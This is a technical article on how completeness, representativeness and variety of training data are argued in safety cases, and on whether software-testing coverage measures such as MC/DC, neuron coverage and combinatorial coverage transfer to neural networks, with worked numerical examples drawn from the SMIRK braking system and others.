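# Measures of variety and completeness for training data in safety assurance, and whether software-testing coverage transfers to neural networks

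## What safety assurance asks of training data, and what coverage means in software

Coverage measures for training data estimate how much of a machine-learning system's intended working conditions its training examples contain. Engineers want these measures because machine learning replaces written rules with a model fitted to examples, and someone has to argue that the examples were enough before the model is used in a car, an aircraft or a clinic. Many of the measures come from software testing, where "coverage" means the share of a program that a set of tests runs. Researchers disagree about whether this idea applies to learned models.

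SMIRK, an emergency braking system, is a small example of what safety assurance requires of training data. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it in a driving simulator and, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), published the complete safety argument for its pedestrian detector, a neural network that examines the camera image when the radar detects something ahead. They deliberately limited the system to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, moving in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. Even so, they had to show that their images covered what the car would encounter there, so they wrote requirements for the data. The images had to include every type of pedestrian the car could encounter, every pace from standing still to 15 km/h, distances from 10 to 100 metres, and every angle from which the camera could capture an upright person.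 They then scripted 616 scenes for each of eight pedestrian figures, 4,928 in all.

Comparing the scripts with the requirements reveals two gaps. The scripts include speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, but not zero. The detector also learned from only three of the eight pedestrian figures, two men and a woman in casual or business clothes. The child and the road worker appear only in the images that Borg and colleagues held back for the final test. They separated the figures on purpose, because images from such a plain world look much alike, and a detector tested on the same figures it was trained on would have an easier test. As a result, the full collection contains all eight pedestrian types, but the training set does not. A coverage score ought to help answer questions such as whether a detector trained this way will miss children.

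### The safety case, and the specification in the data

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author splits a claim about the system into smaller and smaller claims until a piece of evidence can settle each one. The SMIRK team took its method from *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). In AMLAS, one branch of the argument claims that the data are sufficient. Two smaller claims support it, that the team asked for the right data and that it got what it asked for. Good data make a safe model possible, but Hawkins and colleagues concede that no dataset can guarantee one.

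The strength of an argument of this sort depends on how well it answers objections. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote argument templates for the British defence laboratory Dstl, call these objections "defeaters". They distinguish reasons to think a claim false from reasons to doubt its support, and give insufficient test coverage as an example of the second kind. A high coverage score removes a particular doubt, such as the worry that nobody looked at the dusk images, but it is not direct evidence that the system works.

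For ordinary software, the data branch would be a side matter. Engineers write down what the program must do, other engineers write the code, and a reviewer can trace a line of code back to the requirement behind it. Nobody can write such requirements for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) write in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that data determine the behaviour of a learned component, whereas instructions determine that of a classical one. Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) argue in *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* that the dataset may be the complete specification when engineers can state the wanted behaviour only as pairs of inputs and correct outputs. On that view, the missing child in SMIRK's training images resembles a missing clause in a requirements document, though it is harder to notice because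 nobody reads a dataset from beginning to end.

Engineers specify what the data should contain using the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as weather, light, road type and traffic. The concept came from the car industry, according to *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), and aviation has since adopted it. An ODD can be as narrow as SMIRK's country road in clear daylight or as broad as "all UK roads, day and night", for which it is much harder to collect enough images.

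Every judgement of completeness depends on how the team defines the ODD. Borg and colleagues chose the pedestrians for SMIRK's domain from the simulator's catalogue of objects, in which all the children are boys and all the road workers are men, so a dataset can count as complete without including any girls. The choice of factors raises the same difficulty. Picard and colleagues, who were working on a system that reads railway signals, point out that train drivers know speed and changes of contrast matter. But a factor that makes no difference to a human driver, such as temperature, may affect a learned model, and the team has to list the factors before it knows which ones will. Picard and colleagues suggest following the light from signal to sensor and noting everything that could alter the image on the way, including the banking of the track and the vibration of the camera. This is sensible,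 but it cannot prove that the list is complete.

### Completeness, representativeness and variety

Completeness is the degree to which a dataset contains every kind of situation in the operational design domain. Representativeness is the degree to which it has those situations in the same proportions as real use. Variety, or diversity, is how much the items differ from one another, whatever the domain requires. People often use the three words as if they meant one thing, and a dataset of ten photographs is enough to pull them apart. Suppose the domain has two kinds of pedestrian and two kinds of light, and suppose we know how often each combination occurs on the road. Here are three ways to fill the ten places:

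| Situation | Share in real use | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, daylight | 70% | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Child, daylight | 20% | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Adult, dusk | 8% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Child, dusk | 2% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose sets A and B show the same adult and child on the same stretch of road, in frames taken moments apart, while set C shows ten people of different build and dress on ten different roads. Set A is complete, but it has ten times too many children at dusk and hardly any variety. Set B matches the true proportions as closely as ten pictures can, but it has no child at dusk. Set C has by far the most variety, but it misses three of the four situations.

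A larger dataset eases the conflict between completeness and representativeness, but the size needed grows as situations get rarer. If a team draws *n* pictures independently and at random from real use, a situation with frequency *p* is absent from all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get that below 5%, *n* has to be roughly 3/*p*. That means about 150 pictures for the child at dusk, and about 300,000 for something that appears in one picture out of 100,000. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so they do not count as independent pictures. Rare and dangerous situations matter most in a safety case, so teams usually collect or simulate them on purpose, which makes the data somewhat less representative.

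The literature on assurance sorts these qualities differently. Its standard list comes from Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey that names four properties a dataset should have:

- *Relevant*: the data match the intended domain. German road signs are no use for a car on British roads.
- *Complete*: the samples spread suitably over the domain, in suitable combinations. A set of animal pictures in which the background gives away the species fails here.
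- *Balanced*: the classes and features have reasonable shares within the dataset itself, without regard to the world outside.
- *Accurate*: sensors, labels and processing have not distorted the samples.

Hawkins and colleagues included the four in their guidance, and the SMIRK team organised its data requirements under them. The guidance also gives an example of how a skewed feature can go unnoticed. Men made up 93.6% of the patients whose records trained DeepMind's model for detecting acute kidney failure, though the model was meant for both sexes.

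The list has no separate entry for variety, and sources differ on where representativeness belongs. Ashmore and colleagues include it in "complete" when they ask for suitable distributions. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, put it under relevance. Picard and colleagues define a representative sample as one whose key features have the same distribution as the actual population, but later write that completeness "boils down to being representative" of all foreseeable conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in a passage quoted by Aviation Today (2021), writes "completeness/representativeness". This blurring does some harm because set A and set B would both pass under a loose enough reading, even though they fail in opposite ways.

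Strict completeness is out of reach for most real systems. Picard and colleagues contrast a training set with an airport database, which can list all the runways in France. No one can list every possible camera image, so engineers divide the domain into coarse categories and count those. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a road-sign reader with 43 signs, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction, which already makes 16,856 combinations. They expect a team to find the combinations with no data and explain why each gap does no harm, which is a matter of judgement. Ashmore and colleagues listed measuring completeness over the operational domain as an open problem.

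### Coverage in ordinary software

Software testers faced a version of this problem long before machine learning. A program may accept more inputs than anyone could ever try, so they needed some way of knowing when a set of tests had left something out. Their answer was to count parts of the program instead of inputs. Take four lines that decide whether a car should brake:

```
1  brake = False
2  if object_ahead and (near or closing_fast):
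3      brake = True
4  return brake
```

*Statement coverage* is the share of lines that at least one test runs. A single test with all three conditions true runs all four lines and scores 100%, but it doesn't show what happens when the car should not brake, because it never skips line 3. *Branch coverage* is the share of decision outcomes that at least one test produces. Line 2 has two outcomes, "yes" and "no", so full branch coverage needs a second test, such as one with all three conditions false.

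Two tests still leave the inside of line 2 nearly unexamined. Suppose the programmer had typed `and` where the line has `or`. Both tests would give the right answer and the mistake would survive with full branch coverage. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) closes this hole. On top of branch coverage, it requires each condition to take both values and the tests to show that each one can change the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. Four tests are enough for line 2 as printed:

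| Test | object_ahead | near | closing_fast | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in `object_ahead`, tests 1 and 3 only in `near`, and tests 3 and 4 only in `closing_fast`. Trying every combination of the three conditions would take eight tests. With ten conditions it would take 1,024, while eleven are often enough for MC/DC. On the mistyped line, MC/DC would require a test with an object that is closing fast but not yet near. The program would fail to brake, and the tester would see the error. Aviation rules require MC/DC for the most critical code, whose failure could cause a crash.

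When tests leave a line of code uncovered, an engineer can find out why by reading the program, and each cause has its own repair. The tests may omit a case that the requirements mention, or the requirements may omit a case that a programmer thought of anyway. The line may also be dead code that no input can reach, or it may be switched off in this version of the product.

Covering a line means much less, only that the line ran at least once, and it may still be wrong for the next value. None of the three measures can reveal code that nobody wrote. If the programmer forgot to handle a failed radar, the four lines above can reach full MC/DC and the car will still drive on. Even for ordinary programs, researchers disagree about how well code coverage predicts the quality of a set of tests.

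### From programs to networks

A neural network is a large arithmetic formula arranged in *layers* of *neurons*. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's *activation* for that input. The first layer receives the pixel values, more than six million for one high-definition colour frame, and the last produces the output. The *training set* is a collection of inputs *x* with their correct outputs *y*, which we assume come from some unknown function *f*. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network computes a function *h* close to *f* on those examples. The *test set* (software engineers say "test suite") is a separate collection for examining the trained network.

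The code that does this arithmetic contains few decisions. One photograph runs almost every line of it, which brings statement coverage near 100%, yet nothing in the code corresponds to a child or to dusk. Some researchers therefore count parts of the network instead. Neuron coverage, for example, is the share of neurons that at least one input activates above a threshold. Other researchers count situations in the dataset.

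Any of these measures can be computed on test data or training data, and the score means something different in each case. SMIRK's held-back test images include the child, so a measure computed on them helps show how thoroughly the detector was tested. The same measure computed on the training images, where the child is missing, describes the data from which the detector learned. The two sets should also differ in makeup, since Paterson and colleagues want test data to lean towards difficult cases and do not require them to be balanced or complete. Only evidence about failures in use can show whether either score predicts reliability, which is the probability of working without failure over a stated period or number of uses in real operation.

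## How coverage is measured inside a neural network

All the measures that look inside a network start from the same record. A tester runs every input *x* of a test set *T* through the trained network and writes down the activation φ(*x*, *n*) of each neuron *n*. A coverage criterion lists targets, for instance that each neuron should exceed 0.5 at least once, and the score is the share of those targets that the test set hits. A network with three neurons in a single layer is enough to show how the main criteria differ. Suppose three inputs produce these activations:

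| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 1.4 | 0 | 0.6 |

No activation is negative because these neurons use ReLU, the common function that turns negative sums into zero.

### Neuron coverage

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, introduced neuron coverage, the first criterion of this kind. With a threshold *t*, its formula is:

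NC(*T*) = (number of neurons *n* with φ(*x*, *n*) > *t* for some *x* in *T*) / (number of neurons)

At a threshold of 0.5, inputs A and B cover neurons 1 and 2, so coverage is 2/3. Input C raises neuron 3 to 0.6, which brings coverage to 100%. After that, no test can change the score. The result also depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0, inputs A and B alone reach 100%, while at 0.75 all three inputs together reach only 2/3.

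The original formula has "for all" where it should have "for some". Read literally, it would count only the neurons that every input activates, so adding tests could never raise the score. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear.

Pei and colleagues compared neurons to the statements of a program. They ran ten random test inputs through each of 15 networks. The inputs executed every line of the Python code but activated only 0.3% to 33.1% of the neurons at a threshold of 0.75. The set of active neurons depends on what the image shows. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, each image activated roughly 84 neurons. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, compared with about 46 for two images of different digits.

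However, neuron coverage cannot detect the gap in their motivating example. They imagine a network that tells cars from faces, with one neuron for "nose" and another for "red", and suggest that ordinary tests will miss the clown whose red nose activates both. A plain face and a red car would already activate the two neurons separately, so adding the clown would not increase neuron coverage.

How quickly neuron coverage reaches 100% depends partly on how an active neuron is defined. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, note that a few training images can be enough, and Huang, in slides also titled *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, calls full coverage "too easy" to reach. But Pei and colleagues used all 10,000 test digits and reached only 57.7% to 83.6% on their three digit-recognition networks. Huang counts a neuron as active when its sum is above zero, whereas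 Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 for this measurement and, where layers had different output ranges, rescaled the activations first.

For each input, the rescaling subtracts a layer's lowest activation from every activation in that layer and divides by the difference between the highest and the lowest, so the values run from 0 to 1. Input C then becomes (1, 0, 0.43), neuron 3 no longer reaches 0.5, and coverage stays at 2/3. In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) object that the same rescaled value means different things for different inputs. In the example, neuron 1 is rescaled to 1 for both A and C, although its activation was 0.9 for A and 1.4 for C. They also object to using one threshold for all neurons, since a neuron whose activations are always small may never count as covered. Two published figures for neuron coverage are therefore comparable only if they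 use the same threshold and scaling.

### Ranges taken from the training data

Ma and colleagues replace the threshold shared by all neurons with a separate range for each one. They run the whole training set through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest activation. Activations between these limits form the neuron's "major function region", and those outside form its "corner-case region".

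*k-multisection neuron coverage* measures how thoroughly the tests explore the ordinary range. The tester cuts each neuron's range into *k* equal sections and counts those into which at least one activation falls:

KMNC(*T*, *k*) = (number of sections hit, over all neurons) / (*k* × number of neurons)

Suppose all three example neurons have a training range of 0 to 1 and *k* is 4, which makes 12 sections. Inputs A and B together hit two sections of each neuron, so coverage is 6/12. Input C, which completed neuron coverage, adds only the 0.5 to 0.75 section of neuron 3, raising coverage to 7/12. Its most unusual activation, 1.4, adds nothing because it lies outside the training range.

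Two other criteria pick up that activation. *Strong neuron activation coverage* is the share of neurons that some input drives above high*ₙ*, and input C takes it from 0 to 1/3. *Neuron boundary coverage* also includes the lower limits:

NBC(*T*) = (neurons driven above high*ₙ* + neurons driven below low*ₙ*) / (2 × number of neurons)

Boundary coverage here is 1/6. It could never exceed 3/6, because a ReLU neuron whose training range starts at zero cannot output a value below zero. Ma and colleagues suspect that ReLU also explains why strong-activation coverage was higher than boundary coverage in most of their measurements.

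These scores also depend on settings. On LeNet-4, a digit network with 148 neurons, the standard test set covered 70.4% of the sections when *k* was 1,000 and 39.7% when *k* was 10,000. Boundary coverage on the same network was 9.1%, but dropped to 0.3% when Ma and colleagues moved each limit outwards by one standard deviation of the neuron's activations.

The number of test inputs also limits the multisection scores. Each input can hit at most one section per neuron, so a test set with fewer inputs than there are sections per neuron cannot reach 100%. Ma and colleagues tested two larger image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-50, with 5,000 photographs and 10,000 sections per neuron, so the highest possible score was 50%. They reported 13.5% for VGG-19 and 22.8% for ResNet-50.

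*DeepGauge* also defines two criteria that do not use the training data. *Top-k neuron coverage* is the share of neurons that are among the *k* most active in their layer for at least one input. With *k* = 1, the three example inputs cover neurons 1 and 2, which is a coverage of 2/3. With *k* = 2, they cover all three neurons. *Top-k neuron patterns* counts the different sets of most active neurons that the inputs produce, where each set combines the top *k* neurons from every layer. In a small network, this count gives some information about variety. For example, 10,000 digits produced only 76 top-1 patterns in LeNet-1, which has 52 neurons. In VGG-19 and ResNet-50, however, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns, so the count measured little more than the size of the test set.

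### Neurons in combination

*Combinatorial (t-way) testing*, an established method for ordinary software, aims to cover every combination of values that any *t* factors can take. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) presents DeepCT, which applies this method to the neurons within a layer and so can cover cases such as two neurons being active at once. Each neuron is either on or off, so a pair has four possible states and a group of *t* neurons has 2^*t*. *Dense coverage* is the share of all these states, across all groups, that the tests produce. *Sparse coverage* is stricter because it counts only the share of groups for which the tests produce every state. In the paper's example with four neurons, the tests produce every state of four of the six pairs and half the states of the other two, so sparse coverage is 66.6% and dense coverage is 83.3%.

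The three-neuron example does worse. At a threshold of 0.5, the inputs produce these states:

- A: on, off, off
- B: on, on, off
- C: on, off, on

Neuron 1 is never off, so the test set covers only two of the four states of each pair that includes it. It covers three of the four states of the pair formed by neurons 2 and 3, which are never on together. Although the test set has full neuron coverage, its dense 2-way coverage is 7/12 and its sparse 2-way coverage is zero.

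Sun and colleagues looked at neurons in adjacent layers instead. They adapted MC/DC, the aviation criterion under which tests must show that each condition can change a decision by itself. A neuron in one layer plays the part of the decision, and the neurons of the layer before it are the conditions. A neuron's *sign* is positive when ReLU leaves its sum unchanged and negative when ReLU cuts the sum to zero. Two tests achieve *sign-sign coverage* of a pair of neurons if three things hold:

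- the condition neuron changes sign between the two tests;
- every other neuron in its layer keeps its sign;
- the decision neuron changes sign.

The score is the share of all such neuron pairs that some two tests cover.

Sun and colleagues illustrate this with a small network in which a decision neuron *d* receives activations from three neurons, *p*, *q* and *r*, and computes 2*p* − 7*q* + *r*. One input gives the three neurons the sums 0.4, 0 and −0.1. ReLU turns −0.1 into 0, so *d* is 0.8. Another input gives −1, 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0, 2 and 0, so *d* is −14. Between the two inputs, *p* is the only neuron in its layer that changes sign, and *d* also changes sign, so the inputs cover the pair (*p*, *d*).

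Sign-sign coverage does not prove that the condition neuron had an effect of its own, because another neuron can keep its sign while its value changes a great deal. In this example, if *p* alone had fallen to zero, *d* would have been 0, which still counts as positive. The whole −14 comes from *q*, which rose from 0 to 2 without changing sign. In ordinary MC/DC, a condition has only two values, so keeping it the same rules it out as the cause.

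Because signs miss part of what happens in a network, Sun and colleagues defined three more versions. In *value-sign coverage*, for example, no neuron in the first layer changes sign, but the condition neuron's value changes by an amount the tester considers sufficient, and the decision neuron changes sign. The other two versions require a sufficient change in the decision neuron's value instead of a change of sign. All four versions also work for groups of neurons. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) uses this to make the criteria easier to apply to large image networks, by treating each *feature map* as a unit. A feature map is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image.

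*Path coverage* extends the idea over several layers. A path takes one neuron from each of several consecutive layers, and its state records which of those neurons are on. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes a version called DeepPath. In its fullest form, the score is the share of all possible path states that the tests produce. Three layers of 1,000 neurons contain a billion paths with eight states each, so even a very large test set produces a small fraction of them. Huang calls a path that includes every neuron in the network an activation pattern, and compares it with one complete route through a program. He puts the number of such patterns at more than 2^10,000.

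### Surprise adequacy

*Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim et al., 2018) bases its measure on the training data instead of on the parts of the network. *Surprise adequacy* is how far the network's internal response to an input lies from its responses to the training data. The response is an *activation trace* α(*x*), the list of activations of a chosen set of neurons, usually one layer. There are two main ways to compute surprise adequacy.

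*Likelihood-based surprise* estimates how common such a trace is in the training data. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump at every training trace and adds the bumps together. The resulting density *f* is high where many training traces lie close together. The surprise of an input *x* is −log *f*(α(*x*)), which is large when few training inputs produced similar traces.

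*Distance-based surprise* is for classifiers and uses two distances. Take the class that the network assigns to *x*, and find the training input *x*ₐ of that class whose trace is nearest. Then find the training input *x*_b of any other class whose trace is nearest to that of *x*ₐ:

DSA(*x*) = (distance from α(*x*) to α(*x*ₐ)) / (distance from α(*x*ₐ) to α(*x*_b))

Suppose the training set contains only inputs A and B, which belong to different classes, and the network assigns a new input C to A's class. The distance from C to A is 0.58 and the distance from A to B is 0.91, so the surprise of C is 0.58/0.91, or about 0.64. A value well above 1 would mean that C is much farther from A than A is from B.

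Unlike the other criteria, surprise gives each input its own score, as *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) points out, so a tester can also use it to sort inputs. *Surprise coverage* turns the scores into a measure of a whole test set. The tester chooses an upper limit, cuts the range from zero to that limit into equal buckets, and computes

SC(*T*) = (number of buckets that contain the surprise of at least one input) / (number of buckets)

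The upper limit reflects Kim and colleagues' view that a good test input is "sufficiently but not overtly surprising". An image of pure noise may be extremely surprising, but it has little to do with driving. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a broad survey of the field, still described it as an open question whether surprise can show where a model's competence ends.

### What the training data contribute

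The criteria differ in how much they need from the training set:

| Criterion | Use of the training data | Settings the tester chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | None | Threshold, scaling |
| k-multisection coverage | Lowest and highest activation of each neuron | Number of sections |
| Boundary and strong-activation coverage | Lowest and highest activation of each neuron | None in the basic form |
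| Top-k coverage and patterns | None | *k* |
| Combinations within a layer | None | Size of the combinations, threshold |
| Pairs in adjacent layers | None | Sufficient change, in the versions that use values |
| Path coverage | None | Length of the paths, threshold |
| Surprise coverage | Activation traces, as a basis for comparison | Neurons, upper limit, number of buckets |

Even the criteria that use the training data only compare test inputs with those data, and do not measure whether the data are sufficient. Boundary coverage computed on the training set itself is always zero, because no activation can lie outside limits set by the same images. The distance-based surprise of a training image is also zero, because its nearest neighbour is the image itself.

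Gaps in the training data are therefore hard to detect from these scores. The SMIRK pedestrian detector learned only from images of adults, so its neurons' ranges would come from those images, and a test set of adults could in principle cover every section of the ranges. Images of children might fall outside the ranges, or they might activate the same neurons about as strongly as images of adults. A tester would need images of children to find out, and would already have to know that children were missing from the training data.

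### Three properties of a sound score

In ordinary software testing, adding a test never lowers the coverage score, the order of the tests doesn't affect it, and the score has a maximum, so a project can aim for 80% or 100%. A criterion for neural networks has all three properties if its list of targets is fixed before testing begins and each target counts as covered from the first time an input hits it. Neuron coverage meets these conditions, as do multisection, boundary and top-k neuron coverage, the criteria for combinations, pairs and paths, and surprise coverage with fixed buckets.

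Other criteria lack at least one of the properties. Guo and colleagues observe that counts of top-k patterns and of the clusters a test set forms have no well-defined maximum. They see some benefit in this, because an open-ended count can register finer differences. But a safety engineer who counts 4,999 patterns cannot tell how much remains untested.

*Gradient vector coverage* depends on the order of the inputs. It computes a list of numbers from each input and counts the input if that list is farther than a set distance from every earlier list. Suppose each list holds one number, the set distance is 1, and three inputs have the values 0, 0.6 and 1.2. Two inputs count in the order 0, 1.2, 0.6, but only one counts in the order 0.6, 0, 1.2. Under some criteria, adding an input can also lower coverage. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can happen with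 NLC, a newer criterion that uses the variance of activations, when the added input is close to the average. It also shows that a revised version of NLC avoids this problem but depends on the order of the inputs.

A coverage score that can fall as a team adds tests is awkward for a safety case, because the team could improve the score by deleting valid tests. A score that depends on test order is also awkward, because an assessor who runs the same tests in a different order may get a different result.

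### Computing cost, and language models

Every criterion requires the tester to run the network once on each test input. The criteria differ in how much more computation and memory they need, and Ren and colleagues worked out how these requirements grow. Neuron coverage needs the least, with one comparison per neuron for each input and one yes-or-no value stored per neuron. Boundary and strong-activation coverage also require a pass over the training set to find the limits. Multisection coverage requires that pass and a stored mark for every section of every neuron. For ResNet-50, which has 94,059 neurons, using 1,000 sections per neuron requires about 94 million marks, which an ordinary computer can hold.

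Sign-sign coverage takes much more computation because it compares tests two at a time. A set of 5,000 inputs makes about 12.5 million pairs, and Ren and colleagues estimate that the work for each pair grows with the square of the number of neurons. The number of combinations within a layer and the number of paths across layers grow faster still. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 2 million on/off states for pairs of neurons and 1.3 billion for triples.

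These differences determine which measures a tester can use on a *transformer*, the type of network behind today's language models. Ren and colleagues studied transformers of up to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They kept neuron, multisection, boundary and strong-activation coverage, the two versions of NLC, and *causality-aware coverage*, which is the share of connections between neurons whose influence the test results reveal. They computed the last one on only three layers to limit the computation. They left out DeepCT and path coverage because the computing resources required grow exponentially, and sign-sign and top-k coverage because they require more resources than most of the others. Leaving out top-k neuron coverage seems stricter than their own analysis requires, because it only involves sorting the activations in each layer, and the heavy resource use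 comes from storing patterns.

It is also less obvious what counts as a neuron in a transformer. Transformers process text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and each internal unit has a separate activation for every token. Ren and colleagues counted the outputs of the attention blocks, which relate tokens to one another, and the feed-forward blocks, which process each token further, as neurons. They excluded the intermediate values that the attention blocks use to compute their weights. They then averaged each unit's activations over all tokens in the text.

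Averaging gives a stable number per text, but it can hide brief, strong responses. If a unit reaches 5 on one word of a 100-word text and zero on the rest, its average is 0.05, too low to pass any usual threshold. The earlier criterion MNCOVER, which Guo and colleagues describe, avoids some of this by measuring individual tokens and the attention between pairs of tokens. It divides the ranges seen in training into sections, much as multisection coverage does, and leaves out tokens and pairs of little importance.

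Saturation persists in these larger networks. With 5,000 texts, Ren and colleagues measured these values of neuron coverage in two language models:

| Threshold | BERT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 96.6% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 60.3% |
| 0.75 | 83.0% | 37.1% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the same texts give almost full coverage of one model but far from full coverage of the other. Multisection coverage was 99.6% for BERT and 98.9% for Llama 2 with ten sections, and fell to 93.0% and 87.5% with 100 sections.

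### The methods now in use

Researchers have proposed dozens of further criteria. The survey by Guo and colleagues includes criteria for recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, and for agents that learn by trial and error. Some newer criteria trace a decision back through the network to find the neurons that contributed most to it, then measure coverage only on those. This leaves fewer targets to cover and ties them more closely to the decision, but the tester needs the network's weights or gradients. Guo and colleagues count 13.9% of the criteria as requiring this level of access. Another 73.4% require some internal information, such as activations, and 12.7% use only inputs and outputs. A company that buys access to a model through an online service can usually compute only the criteria that use inputs and outputs.

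Until recently a team that wanted to compare criteria had to assemble them from separate research programs, some of which no longer ran. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, combined a selection in one framework with a common command. It includes neuron, multisection, boundary, strong-activation and top-k coverage and both forms of surprise, but no criterion for combinations within a layer, pairs in adjacent layers or paths. It also offers three kinds of measure that do not count neurons:

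- *Input distribution coverage* looks at the variety of the inputs themselves.
- *Decision-boundary coverage* measures how well the tests explore the borders between classes.
- A *mutation score* comes from damaging the model or its training process on purpose, many times over. It is the share of the damaged models that the test set can tell apart from the original.

A user of ADEPT supplies a trained model and a test set, plus the training set for criteria that need it. ADEPT then does the preparation each method requires, such as recording the neurons' ranges or extracting activation traces. These steps can take a long time, so it stores the results for later runs. For now it accepts only models built with the Keras library, which excludes many current systems.

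Kao and colleagues let the user save time by recording the neurons' ranges from only a fraction of the training data. This setting matters in a safety case because it can raise boundary coverage without any change to the model or the tests. Ranges recorded this way can be narrower than the full ranges but never wider, and when they are narrower, some activations that were ordinary in training count as out of range.

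## How completeness and variety are measured on the data itself

A team can also measure a dataset without running the trained network. It describes each item by a few *factors*, such as the light or the road surface, and counts which values occur. This method suits a customer who has bought a model but has no right to look inside it. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) consider this case in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. The team can also use these counts to find gaps in the training data, which it cannot do with scores based on neurons.

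### Combinations of conditions

*Combinatorial (t-way) coverage* is the share of all valid combinations of *t* factor values that appear in a dataset *D*:

CC*ₜ*(*D*) = (number of valid *t*-way combinations in *D*) / (number of valid *t*-way combinations)

Suppose a team describes its road images by light (day or night), surface (dry, wet or snow) and object (car, pedestrian or cyclist). Light and surface form six pairs of values, light and object another six, and surface and object nine, which makes 21 pairs. There are 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 triples. Each image contains three pairs, and nine images are enough to cover all 21. This table gives the light in each of the nine:

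| Surface | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | day | night | night |
| Wet | night | day | day |
| Snow | night | day | day |

The 2-way coverage is 100%, but the 3-way coverage is only 9/18, or 50%. For example, the images include snow at night, a cyclist at night and a cyclist on snow, but no cyclist on snow at night. Such gaps matter because accidents can involve several conditions at once. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* (Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a case in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck.

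Larger combinations quickly become too numerous to cover. Ten factors with five values each give 1,125 pairs, 15,000 triples and 9,765,625 full combinations. Any two of these factors form 25 value pairs and each image shows only one, so covering all the pairs takes at least 25 images. Covering the triples takes at least 125, and covering the full combinations takes nearly ten million. The road-sign reader in Hawkins and colleagues' example has 16,856 full combinations but only 1,107 pairs. Testers of ordinary software have another reason to stop at pairs, because the number of additional faults that larger combinations trigger drops rapidly beyond that point, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026).

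Two teams can report different coverage for the same data if one counts pairs of values and the other counts pairs of factors. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei use the stricter count, in which a pair of factors is covered only if all its value pairs appear. In their example, four tests of four yes-or-no factors cover two of the six factor pairs, a score of 33.3%, although the tests include at least half the value pairs of every factor pair. They also applied this count to 7,489 tests of spacecraft software with 82 variables. The engineers who wrote those tests had not aimed to cover combinations, but the tests covered 82% of the factor pairs.

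Someone has to choose the factors and their values. A continuous quantity such as speed needs bins, and a gap inside a bin then goes unnoticed. With a bin from 0 to 2 metres per second, for instance, nobody would notice that SMIRK's scripts contain no pedestrian standing still. For handwritten digits, Cody and colleagues used four factors:

- the digit itself;
- whether it has a closed loop;
- its average pixel value, in four bands;
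- its region on a map of the images that another network had learned.

They added the map because the loop and the pixel average hardly change when a digit is rotated. They also assigned the loop by label, so a 4 written with a closed top counts as open. Assigning it by label makes half of the 20 pairs of digit and loop invalid, so they have to leave those pairs out of the total.

The coverage score includes only the factors the team has listed, so gaps in other factors don't lower it. Suppose all nine road images come from a camera with a clean lens. If the team adds the lens as a fourth factor, either clean or dirty, the number of pairs rises from 21 to 37. The same images cover 29 of these, so coverage falls from 100% to 78%.

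### Comparing one dataset with another

Combinatorial coverage requires a list of every valid combination. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) avoided this by comparing two datasets directly. *Set-difference coverage* is the share of value combinations in one dataset that are missing from another:

SDCC*ₜ*(*B*, *A*) = (number of *t*-way combinations in *B* but not in *A*) / (number of *t*-way combinations in *B*)

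The name is confusing because a high score means a large gap. A score of 0 means that *A* contains every combination in *B*, and a score of 1 means that *A* contains none of them.

The order of the datasets matters. Suppose the training images show every object on every surface, but only by day, which makes 15 pairs. Recordings from use show every object by day and by night, but never on snow, which makes 16 pairs. The two datasets share 11 pairs, and the score depends on the direction:

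- Use contains five pairs that training lacks, all involving night. SDCC₂(use, training) is 5/16, or 31%.
- Training contains four pairs that use lacks, all involving snow. SDCC₂(training, use) is 4/15, or 27%.

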